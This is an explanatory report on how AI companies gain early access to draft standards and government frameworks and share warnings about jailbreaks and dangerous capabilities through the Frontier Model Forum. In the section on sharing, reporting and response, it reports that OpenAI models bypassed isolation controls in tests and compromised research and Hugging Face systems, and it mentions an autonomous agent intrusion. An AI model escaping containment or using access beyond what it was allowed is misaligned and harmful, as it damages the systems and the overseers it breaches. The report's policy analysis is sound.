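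The start of drafting is hard to date, so the length of committee members' head start over the public can only be given as a range. It was at most 29 months, because the quality-management text was written in response to a Commission request made 29 months before the enquiry opened. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) described the status of JTC 21's drafts by March 2025, seven months before the enquiry. If the quality-management text was in circulation by then, members had a head start of at least seven months.

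After the enquiry closed, the committee could also follow the revisions for just over six months, from 22 January until the announcement on 30 July, while most outsiders had only the October draft.

The October draft also referred readers to an annex of the risk-management standard for more on the scope of fundamental rights. That standard was still a working draft. JTC 21's members could look up the annex, but the public had to wait another seven months for the risk-management draft to reach enquiry.

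Even during an enquiry, access varies by country. The Greek standards body posted the quality-management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), on its website. DIN published a German and English edition on 20 February 2026, at prices from €149.80, and took comments until 20 April. By then the European enquiry had been closed for about three months and the formal vote had less than eight weeks left. A comment that arrived in April seems unlikely to have changed much.

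CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. Under EU law, a standard counts as harmonised if it was written in response to a request from the Commission; nothing more is required. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a database of digital rules, lists the standard as in force since 14 October 2026. But the Commission had not yet cited it in the Official Journal when Lumenova updated its post after the July approval, so a company that adopted it at that point was preparing for a legal benefit that did not yet exist.

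### The EU code of practice

JTC 21's current work covers high-risk systems. Until a harmonised standard is available for general-purpose models, the AI Act lets providers of those models use a code of practice to show that they meet their duties. The code therefore affects frontier companies more directly than EN 18286 does, and it came out of a far more open process.

Independent experts led four working groups, and nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and government could comment. The Commission published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025. Anyone could read the first draft almost eight months before the final version, so a company that only wanted to see the text gained little by taking part.

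Model providers attended separate workshops with the working group chairs who were writing the drafts, in addition to the general meetings. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access, while civil society groups had far fewer chances to discuss the drafts directly with the chairs.

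The Commission had explained before drafting started that the chairs needed to hear from providers in each round because providers would have to follow the code. It had also said it would make minutes of the workshops available to the other participants. This explanation is reasonable up to a point, since only a provider knows, for instance, how long a particular safety test takes on a model the size of its own, and a code written without that knowledge might be unworkable.

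Someone at a workshop can ask a chair whether a paragraph is settled and see which objections the chair takes seriously. A competitor who reads the minutes later will get only part of this information about the next draft. The workshops gave providers some early knowledge, although probably much less than a seat in a JTC 21 working group would have.

### The unpublished American framework

In the United States, three companies commented on a framework that the public was never shown. Around the end of April 2026, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for the government to vet new models, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials until 1 August to write a voluntary framework. Under it, developers would give the government up to 30 days'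 access to their most advanced models before release.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft of the White House's AI framework before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider adds that the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly circulated the draft and that the companies sent back joint edits. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* seems to conflict with this, since its sources said that the three companies and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. The most likely explanation is that the three had read a draft but not the finished version.

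Even those at the briefing left without a copy of the document. Officials would not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies were largely relying on memory, Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported in September. Some of what they learned was also vague. According to the same article, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term, and one source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

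Publication of a formal standard eventually ends the members' advantage, but the White House decided not to publish this framework, so the advantage remained. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed who had access to it as an unanswered question. There is a case for some secrecy, since the order classifies the tests of models' cyber capabilities and the threshold for coverage, but it did not classify the framework itself. A White House official told Axios only that officials would not "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

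Companies that had not taken part had to decide whether to volunteer a model for review without knowing the terms. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears in the industry that some would stay out for this reason. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a further worry among smaller and open-source developers, that customers might come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", even though the scheme was voluntary and left open models out. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that a coalition from both left and right called in September for the framework to be published.

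The administration was more open about a later set of commitments. On 3 December six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to deadlines for safety commitments they had made in September. The White House published the dates that evening, so other companies could read them almost as soon as the six had agreed to them. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027.

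### What studies have measured

Most research on whether companies profit from taking part has looked outside AI. *Scanning the Commons?* (Waguespack and Fleming, 2009) compares venture-funded start-ups in networking and data communications that took part in the IETF, the open body that writes internet specifications, with those that did not. It measures success by whether a start-up went public or was bought by another company, the two main ways investors get their money back.

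Start-ups that took part were more likely to succeed in this sense. Waguespack and Fleming tested four possible reasons:

- the IETF endorsed the start-up's technology as a standard
- the start-up developed its technology openly in the IETF, with or without endorsement
- its staff attended meetings in person
- its staff won leadership positions

Attendance had the strongest effect, along with leadership among start-ups that already attended a lot. Once the analysis accounted for attendance, endorsement made no significant difference. This is surprising, because one would expect a start-up to care most about getting its own technology into the standard.

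The IETF publishes its working drafts online, so start-ups could read them without attending. If attending helped, it must have been in some other way, such as through conversations, contacts or a better sense of which proposals would survive, or perhaps by impressing investors. A related study of IETF start-ups, *Private benefit from public good*, distinguished passive monitoring from technical contribution and leadership. It found that start-ups that participated in any of these ways were generally sold or listed on a stock market sooner, though this did not hold for those with strong protection for their intellectual property.

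Wakke, Blind and Ramel studied 1,561 German companies and measured participation by the number of committee seats each held at DIN. They began with a standard economic formula for what a company should produce given its size:

ln Y = a + b₁ ln L + b₂ ln C + e

Y is the company's profit or value added, L is its number of employees, and C is its capital, such as buildings and machines. The last term, e, is the part of Y that staff and capital do not explain. A company with a high e gets more out of the same resources than its peers, so the researchers used e to measure performance. They then tested whether companies with more committee seats had a higher e, after accounting for other factors such as patents.

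Manufacturers with more seats performed better. There was no clear evidence of such a link among service companies, even those whose patents protected their technology well. An AI company that sells access to a model over the internet is probably more like the service companies, so the link found among manufacturers may not apply to it.

Wakke, Blind and Ramel expected three benefits from participation: early knowledge, the chance to shape a standard around one's own products, and what members learn from each other in committee. A high e could reflect any of these, so the study cannot separately measure the value of seeing a draft early.

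It also cannot easily rule out that better companies are more likely to join. A well-managed company may both use its staff efficiently and send an engineer to DIN, in which case good management, not the committee seat, would explain the good results. There is evidence that companies that join are different to begin with. Wakke, Blind and de Vries found that the Dutch service companies that took part (174 of 5,812, or 3%) were larger and more innovative than the rest. *Explanatory factors for participation in formal standardization processes* (2006) likewise found that larger German companies were more likely to take part.

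Waguespack and Fleming dealt with the problem more directly. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on an outside factor that influences a start-up's success only by affecting whether it attends. Their results held up. But the method is reliable only if the factor has no other influence on success, which is always open to doubt.

A later study of 437 Chinese companies in information technology and the car industry, *Effects of participation in standardization on firm performance from a network perspective*, also found benefits from taking part. Some of the benefit came from "absorptive capacity", a company's ability to take in and use outside knowledge.

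Together, these studies make it fairly likely that taking part benefits some companies, but none of them measures the value of early knowledge separately or covers frontier AI developers.

### When early knowledge misleads

A company that acts on a draft standard risks the draft changing substantially. The scope of the quality-management standard, for example, changed after the enquiry. The October 2025 draft was for "organizations that provide AI systems" and did not mention risk level. The later version adds a sentence saying that it is primarily for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. A developer of low-risk systems that started building a quality system in November 2025 might have decided six months later that the work was unnecessary.

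Political drafts can change faster. Before June 2026, a version of the American executive order gave the government 90 days to review a model before release. The order President Trump signed allowed 30, as Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported. A company that had heard about the longer period and added three months to its release schedule would have delayed its release by two months more than necessary. In the EU code, the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that providers had to assess to a list of further risks to consider.

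Dates are even less reliable than wording. When prEN 18286 went to enquiry, CEN's catalogue listed a publication date of 31 January 2027, but the standard came out six months earlier. The legal deadline for hiring systems and others on the Act's list moved 16 months later. A provider that followed JTC 21 closely in 2025 could still have been wrong about both dates.

Committee members can also cause delays. Wakke, Blind and Ramel cite research finding that standards take longer to finish when members have more commercial interests at stake. Members then have private access to the draft for longer, but they also wait longer to learn whether it will be adopted.

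The risk falls as a draft advances. A working draft is best treated as a list of subjects the rule may cover. It can help a company decide what to investigate, but not what to build. By the enquiry, the structure is usually stable enough for a company to compare its practices with the text and plan the changes that would take longest. By the final vote, the wording is nearly fixed, and the main uncertainty for an AI Act standard is whether the Commission will cite it. Some preparations are worth making at any stage because the company would want them anyway. For example, a developer that improves its incident records because of a draft clause on serious incidents will still have better records if the committee deletes the clause.

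## How companies share information about new risks

Standards committees are too slow for urgent warnings. If a company finds a way to make its model give detailed help with a biological weapon, the same method may work on its rivals' models, and the rivals would want to know within days. Since March 2025, a few large American developers have had a private channel for such warnings, run by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that four of them founded.

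As of June 2026 the Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six were party to the sharing agreement, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), a statement to a House subcommittee by the Forum's executive director.

### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is voluntary, and at its launch only members could send or receive information under it. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. The first example below is the Forum's own, and the other two are invented to fit its definitions.

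- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. One example is a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model answers what its developer trained it to refuse.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might warn that hackers are sending fake job offers to engineers who can reach model weights.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. A company might find in testing that its unreleased model can carry out a cyberattack with little human help.

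By this definition, a threat is something aimed at a model. A gang that uses a chatbot to write scam emails is attacking people, so a report about it would fit the agreement only if the gang had also bypassed the model's safeguards or revealed a dangerous new ability. Much of what an AI company's safety staff deal with every day, such as biased answers or bad medical advice, also seems to fall outside the agreement. The Forum deliberately kept the agreement narrow. The main concerns are advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

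Members' specialists and lawyers spent about a year settling the agreement's scope and legal protections before the companies signed. They had to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which limits what rivals may tell each other. During this period, the Forum also tried a simpler kind of warning. After Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected, the Forum helped notify researchers at other firms. The senders gave up little, because they had already chosen to publish the findings. Making the agreement work is harder, because it also covers findings that a company would rather keep private.

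Recipients of shared information may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, model evaluations, safety research and internal policy. A company could, for example, use a shared jailbreak to train its own model to refuse it, but not to make its product more capable.

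The restriction matters most for capabilities of concern. An account of how a rival's model became good at finding software flaws could help a company prepare its defences, but it could also help the company build a better coding product. The sender would struggle to prove that the company had used the account for its product, because safety and product teams often work on the same model.

### One warning, step by step

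The Forum describes its procedures only in outline, so the details of this example are invented. Testers at Company A find a new kind of jailbreak. They spend two days repeating it on several versions of the company's model to check that the first result was not a fluke.

Testers then have to decide whether the jailbreak qualifies for sharing. A jailbreak is clearly a vulnerability, but the agreement is for serious risks, so a trick that only makes a model swear should not be sent. Competent people can disagree about a jailbreak that works on some dangerous requests and fails on others. On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5, because of a jailbreak that the company called narrow. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman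 (2026) blames the episode partly on obstacles to sharing information, which left the two sides without agreed facts. A busy tester at Company A who has to judge a similar jailbreak alone could easily decide that it is too minor to send.

Suppose the testers decide to send the warning. Their manager wants to fix Company A's model first, since the warning would reveal a vulnerability in its product to five rivals. A delay of a few days is reasonable. But if the fix takes six weeks, the rivals' models may be exposed that whole time without those companies knowing. The Forum has not announced a deadline for sending warnings.

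Next, someone removes the customer's name from the conversation where the jailbreak first appeared, along with anything that reveals how Company A's filters work. The warning must still contain enough detail for others to test it. The company's lawyers also read the message, and they will usually hold it back if they are unsure whether sharing it is legal. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law, which suggests that lawyers do not always know.

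At Company B, the warning has to reach someone with the time and permission to test the jailbreak. According to the Forum's brief, this can fail if recipients get so many unimportant messages that they miss the serious one, or if nobody has the job of receiving that type of message. Company B's testers adapt the jailbreak to their own model. If it works, they know the model is vulnerable, and Company B's own procedures determine what happens next. If it fails, they have learned less, because a slightly different version might succeed.

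Company B may also decide not to reply, since replying would reveal to a competitor whether Company B's product had the same weakness. Company A would then never find out whether the warning was useful, and its manager might be less willing to spend staff time on the next one.

The most serious failure would be for Company A never to send the warning, because its rivals would have no reason to suspect that there was anything to warn them about.

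### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing" to mean incident reporting or incident response as well. The Forum's brief argues that a system built for one of these three activities will do the other two badly.

OpenAI said that in July 2026 its models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) adds that Hugging Face separately described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent that reached some internal datasets and service credentials. To show how the activities differ, the last row of the table gives an example of what each could involve after an incident like this, but it does not describe what the two companies did. The other rows follow the brief.

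| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, often before any harm | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Who is involved | Developers, researchers and governments, in any direction | Usually a company, which notifies an authority | The company's own teams, those affected and outside specialists |
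| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
| Example | Telling other developers how the isolation failed, so that they can check their own | Telling the authority what happened and who was affected | Stopping the models and replacing exposed credentials |

Reporting is usually a legal duty. California's SB 53, for instance, gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A jailbreak that a company's own testers find and nobody has misused would normally not meet the law's definition of such an incident, so other developers would hear of it only if the company chose to tell them. In its brief, the Forum likewise describes near misses in general as better suited to voluntary sharing.

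The Forum stays out of mandatory reporting, according to its slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It also wants lawmakers to ensure that taking part in a sharing group does not accidentally create a duty to report. Otherwise, it argues, companies would have good reason to share less.

The concern that reporting duties would discourage companies from sharing information with the Forum is fair, but it also suits the Forum's members, who would prefer to discuss their failures where regulators cannot hear them. Companies could both share information and report to regulators if the reporting duty depended only on the event. A company would then have to report a reportable incident whether or not it had told the Forum, and discussing a near miss with the Forum would create no new duty. Sharing would still carry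 some risk, and would probably still worry lawyers, because a message to rivals is also a dated record of what the company knew.

### Why rivals share at all

A simple game with hypothetical numbers shows why a company might help its competitors. Suppose two firms each discover one new risk per round. A firm that warns the other loses 1, in staff time and exposure, and the firm that receives the warning gains 3.

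| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A stays silent | A gets 3, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

If the firms play only once, A does better by staying silent whatever B does, because sharing lowers its own payoff by 1. The same is true of B, so neither shares and each gets 0. If both had shared, each would have got 2.

Now suppose that the game repeats, and that a firm which stays silent once never receives another warning. Let *w* be the weight a firm gives to the next round compared with this one. It reflects both the firm's patience and the chance that the two will still be exchanging warnings. A firm that always shares gets

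2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2/(1 − *w*)

A firm that stays silent gets 3 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if 2/(1 − *w*) ≥ 3, which means *w* ≥ 1/3. The firms can therefore keep sharing even if they care about the next round only a third as much as this one.

A larger group makes sharing easier to sustain, at least in theory. If each warning helps five other members, and all five stop warning any member that stays silent, the threshold falls to 1/15, because a firm that saves 1 by staying silent loses warnings worth 15 in every later round.

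However, the game assumes that everyone notices silence, which is the weakest assumption in it. Return to two firms, and suppose that the other firm notices silence with probability *p* in each round. A silent firm can now expect 3/(1 − *w*(1 − *p*)), because it keeps receiving warnings until it is caught. The threshold for sharing becomes

*w* ≥ 1/(1 + 2*p*)

If the other firm notices one time in four, *w* must be at least 2/3, twice the earlier figure. If it never notices, *w* would have to be 1, meaning that the firm cares about every future round as much as the present one. AI companies are probably close to this second case, because a company can rarely tell whether a rival has found nothing or is withholding what it found. The Forum has also not publicly described any penalty for a member that receives information but shares none.

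The game leaves out the harm that a rival's accident would do to other companies, which may be a stronger reason to share than fear of exclusion. If a rival's model helped someone cause a disaster, every AI company would face angry customers and hurried legislation. A firm that expects to lose more than 1 from a rival's accident has a reason to send the warning even if the game is played once. This reason is strongest for the worst risks, which is one argument for the Forum's narrow scope.

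Economists have studied information sharing in computer security since before the Forum existed. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's *Sharing information on computer systems security* (2003) models firms that each decide how much to spend on security. When firms share information, each spends less because it benefits from what the others have learned, but security can still improve. Without an added incentive, however, each firm tries to free-ride by withholding its own information while relying on the others' spending, so firms invest too little. An AI company could free-ride in a similar way by cutting back its own search for jailbreaks and waiting for rivals to report what they find. If all six Forum members did this, they would have little to share.

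The security industry shares threat information mainly through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. Each ISAC collects information from companies in one sector, such as finance or water, and distributes it to the others in that sector. It is hard to measure how many attacks an ISAC prevents, because the number of alerts it sends does not show their effect, and companies that join may already be better protected than those that do not. Studies of standards committees have the same selection problem.

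Information sharing can be fragile. Automated Indicator Sharing is a free US government service through which computers exchange signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of indicators shared through the service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major contributor, a federal agency, stopped sending data over security concerns. The comparison with the Forum's channel is loose, because the service was much larger and carried simpler information. Still, a group of six could be at least as exposed to the loss of one active member.

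### The use against copied models

Established news outlets have described only one use of the channel in any detail, and it concerns model copying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun to exchange information through the Forum about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. In this method, called distillation, a developer puts a very large number of questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation becomes "adversarial" when outsiders do it on a large scale in breach of the provider's terms.

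Meserole presents adversarial distillation as a security threat for two reasons. A foreign rival can gain abilities that state-linked hackers then use against the United States. The copied model also has the original's abilities without its safeguards, so anyone can misuse it if its developer releases it openly. The second argument is good when the copied ability is dangerous in itself, but much weaker for an ability such as summarising contracts.

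The commercial interest is just as clear, since a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model does not want a competitor to sell a cheap imitation. The sharing probably serves both purposes, and the public evidence does not show which matters more. If the three companies also exchange information about copying that involves no dangerous ability, or about copying by an American firm, the commercial motive is probably stronger.

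Distillation also fits the agreement only loosely. Copying a model through false accounts could count as unauthorised access, and therefore as a threat under the Forum's definition, but the Forum does not give distillation as an example when describing its three categories. Members may use shared information only for safety and security, so the case for including distillation depends on Meserole's argument. Competition law also becomes relevant when rivals act together against other competitors, and Meserole told Congress that clearer guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable".

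In the game, this is the easiest kind of information to share. A company that helps two rivals block a copier also hurts one of its own competitors, so it may lose nothing by warning them. The companies' cooperation here shows that the channel works and that their lawyers will let them use it, but it is weak evidence of whether a company would tell its rivals about an embarrassing flaw in its best model.

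### What the public can see

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members have shared information in the categories covered by their information-sharing agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says it has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" requests in biology and cybersecurity, questions that either a student or an attacker might ask. In its May brief, the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

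The Frontier Model Forum has not published figures on how much information its members share under their agreement. *FMF Information Sharing*, its standing page on the agreement, links to three documents published between March 2025 and May 2026. None of them gives the number of items sent, how many members sent one, how long it took or how many models companies repaired as a result. The Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to the end of July 2026, lists no statistical report either. It is therefore impossible to tell from the Forum's publications whether members exchange a few warnings a year or a hundred a month.

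An annual total of warnings, the number of members that contributed and the typical time from discovery to warning would reveal very little about any one company. These figures would also show whether some members receive warnings without sharing any, which, judging by the game, is the main danger. The reasons for discretion apply mainly to more detailed or frequent figures. With only six members, a table of warnings by category could let readers guess which company had a problem. Meserole also wants channels to focus on "signal rather than volume", and counting messages could encourage members to send trivial ones.

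So far, the evidence that the channel improves safety comes from the organisation that runs it, whose members have an interest in the channel being seen as effective. Bloomberg's report gives some independent support for the narrower claim that at least three members use the channel.

### Who is outside the channel

Many developers whose models could have the same flaws are not Forum members. The Forum includes no Chinese or European companies, not even Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, which both signed the Seoul commitments. Nvidia and SpaceX are not members either, although both joined four Forum members in agreeing to deadlines for safety commitments with the White House in December 2026.

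Most developers that specialise in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also not members. Meta is a member, but Nvidia and the start-up Reflection are not. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) names all three as American suppliers of such models. Open-weight developers particularly need warnings before release, because they cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter the day after it learns of a jailbreak.

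The case against sharing warnings with non-members is that a warning about a jailbreak also explains how to carry it out, and each new recipient makes a leak more likely. Members may be especially reluctant to warn companies they accuse of copying their models. Yet if Meserole is right that a copied model loses the original's safeguards, the people who use those copies are among the least protected. A possible compromise would be to send non-members a test for the flaw that reveals as little as possible about how to exploit it. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In its May brief, it was still "working to expand" the arrangement.

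Governments are also outside the agreement, though the Forum is exploring ways to include them. According to Meserole, many frontier developers have separate voluntary channels with the US government, including with CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards. Hersman describes these links as uneven. Companies and officials have fairly developed ways to exchange information about cyberattacks, she writes, but no established mechanism for biological risks. The Forum's agreement covers information about biological risks shared between companies, but it does not give them access to what intelligence agencies know about who is trying to build a weapon.

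### The planned American centre

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about AI security threats across critical industries. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. In February 2026 an official of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that government departments were still passing around a draft plan and that there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Officials were also worried about duplicating the work of private groups, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

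Existing groups had encouraged that worry. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own ISAC, had argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using the current centres, and Meserole later told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be quicker than starting new institutions. IT-ISAC and the Forum would both keep a larger role if Congress took their advice. They may still be right, because trust takes time to build, but an ISAC could admit the open-weight developers, banks and hospitals that the Forum leaves out.

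Since February the administration has launched two other bodies, neither of which is the promised centre. Gold Eagle, which began in July, collects software flaws found by government and industry and coordinates repairs. It deals mainly with weaknesses that AI finds in other software, while the Forum's agreement covers weaknesses and dangers in the models themselves. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises overblown but expected some help in deciding which flaws to fix first.

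In October President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI's security risks. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that CISA, whose parent department was to lead the AI-ISAC, had no visible part in it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force began by telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 12 November its members discussed national standards for developers that would cover both incident reporting and the sharing of cybersecurity information, but they adopted no rule. If the task force treats reporting and sharing as one duty, companies could tell each other less to limit what they have to tell the government, as the Forum fears.

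Legal protection for sharing is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorises companies to exchange signs of cyberattacks and protects them from liability for specified kinds of sharing. It is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). An extension would help AI companies share warnings about hackers, but it would probably do less for warnings that a model can help design a pathogen, because the act covers cyber threats and the defences against them.

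## Turning outside knowledge into changes inside the company

A warning or a draft clause helps a company only if somebody there can act on it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) attaches ten short recommendations to GRC-08 on engaging with outside groups and using what is learned. Five apply to every company in the AI supply chain. These companies should open channels to outside groups, encourage staff to join technical and regulatory discussions, share knowledge with their peers, use what they learn to shape their policies and risk practices, and assign staff to monitor particular bodies, such as SC 42, NIST, the CSA itself and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

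The rest are for model providers, which should join working groups on model governance, contribute to open research and follow proposals for AI auditing. They should also use what they learn to update their internal policies on model risk, and set up "feedback loops" between their engineering and governance teams. These last two recommendations matter most because they involve changes inside the company, while the control itself requires only contact.

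The guidance doesn't specify how many groups a company should join, how often staff should attend or report back, or how much time and money to spend on the work. It also doesn't cover confidentiality or who decides when engineers and the governance team disagree. Some vagueness is sensible in a text meant for both start-ups and large companies, but each company has to fill the gaps itself. Two older guides help. Updegrove's *Getting the Most from Your Membership* advises companies that join standards consortia, and *Guidelines for NIST Staff Participating in Documentary Standards Developing Organizations’ Activities* (Rioux, Puskar and DiBernardo, 2012) sets out the rules for NIST's own employees. Neither is about AI, and both rest more on experience than on data.

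### From choosing a group to changing a practice

A company should start from its own risks and legal duties, then look for groups that work on them. Updegrove warns that a company that joins a group only because similar companies belong is likely to make most of the other mistakes he describes.

Whoever wants to join then writes a short case for membership, explaining what the company hopes to gain, who will attend and how it will use the results. Updegrove recommends a standard template, so that managers can compare proposals, and a single administrator to oversee approvals and renewals. He says large international companies usually have between 50 and several hundred memberships, though this process may seem bureaucratic for a company with only a handful. NIST employees may join only bodies on an approved list, and must ask for any other body to be added first.

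Each membership also needs a named owner. High Table's *How to Implement ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 5.6*, a guide from a company that sells compliance templates, says most implementations fail here because a newsletter that nobody owns goes unread. Giving the owner time for the work matters as much as naming one. At NIST, employees and their managers write standards work into the employee's performance plan, with a time commitment and goals. Without something similar, an engineer at an AI company will probably skip committee meetings whenever a model release is close.

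A delegate needs to know what she may disclose before her first meeting. NIST's staff must never express personal opinions on significant policy issues, since others could mistake them for official positions. Its contractors may join discussions but not represent the agency. An AI company would need further rules on unreleased models and unrepaired flaws. It also needs a consistent position, because it may be represented more than once on the same draft, for example by its own engineers and by a trade association. BSA (2025), a software trade association, asked NIST to protect proprietary information in a planned standard on AI documentation. If a BSA member's engineers were asking for fuller disclosure elsewhere, they would be contradicting the position BSA had taken on the company's behalf.

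After each meeting, the owner records what is new, how settled it is and which team it affects. Rioux and colleagues tell NIST staff to keep their supervisors informed and to pass certain matters higher up, including patent claims, possible antitrust violations and anything that needs broad coordination across the agency. Staff keep their committee files for at least five years after the work ends.

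Somebody with authority then accepts, rejects or defers each item and writes down why. The guides cover this step least. In the trail High Table offers as a model, a developer sees a vulnerability on a forum, posts it in the security team's chat and opens a ticket to patch it. That works when the right action is obvious. A draft clause may take a lot of work to follow, and the committee may later delete it, so a company needs someone who can weigh the work against that risk. If the item is accepted, the last step is to change a policy, a test or a model document and note which outside item prompted the change.

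### A register for an invented provider

Dunmore AI, an invented American company with 300 employees, trains language models and sells access to them. It has 12 memberships: four in formal standards work, three in industry groups and five in open forums. At only four hours a week each, they would take 48 hours, more than one full-time job. Dunmore therefore spends most of its time on three or four groups and only reads what the others publish.

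It keeps all 12 in a register. These are three of the rows, as of early December 2026:

| Group | Purpose | Owner | Confidentiality terms | Last contribution | Resulting changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITS/AI, the US committee for SC 42, and NIST drafts on their way to it | Early knowledge of standards on model documentation | Senior evaluation engineer | NIST drafts are public; only named colleagues may read committee drafts | 11 September 2026: comment on NIST's documentation draft | New model card template, 28 September 2026 |
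| An industry group modelled on the Frontier Model Forum | Warnings about jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities | Head of adversarial testing | Safety and security use only; eight named recipients | 4 November 2026: warning about one jailbreak | Two tests added before release, 19 November 2026 |
| OWASP, an open community for software security | News of attacks on applications built on models | Vacant since May 2026 | None | February 2026: answered a question on a mailing list | None since July 2025 |

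Real registers tend to omit the last two columns. NIST (2012) published one for its information technology laboratory that lists each technical group with the participants and their division. High Table recommends columns for the group's name, type, website, internal owner and relevance. An employee could fill in every column of either register even if the membership had never changed anything.

"None" is sometimes an acceptable entry in the last column, since a group can be worth following for a risk that never materialises. It is more worrying when the owner role is also vacant, as in the OWASP row. An auditor sampling the register would probably start with that row.

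The contribution column is useful because outsiders often cannot see what one company contributed. In September 2025, the Frontier Model Forum commented on NIST's outline for a standard on testing AI. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) draws on the technical expertise of member firms but was submitted under the Forum's name, so a member that had supplied half the content would need its own records to show it.

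### One clause, from draft to model card

The change in the first row began with a real document, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which NIST published as a draft in July 2026. It is a "zero draft", a text that NIST prepares as a thorough starting point for a standards body. NIST will submit the finished version to INCITS/AI, which may propose it to SC 42 as a new international project.

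The draft includes a template for model cards, the public documents in which developers describe a model's uses, tests and limits. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) had asked reviewers which parts of the templates should be required. In the July draft, most of the fields for models are recommended, optional or dependent on circumstances. One field that the default template always requires is an identifier for the card's version, because a developer may publish several cards for the same model, for example to add information or correct an error.

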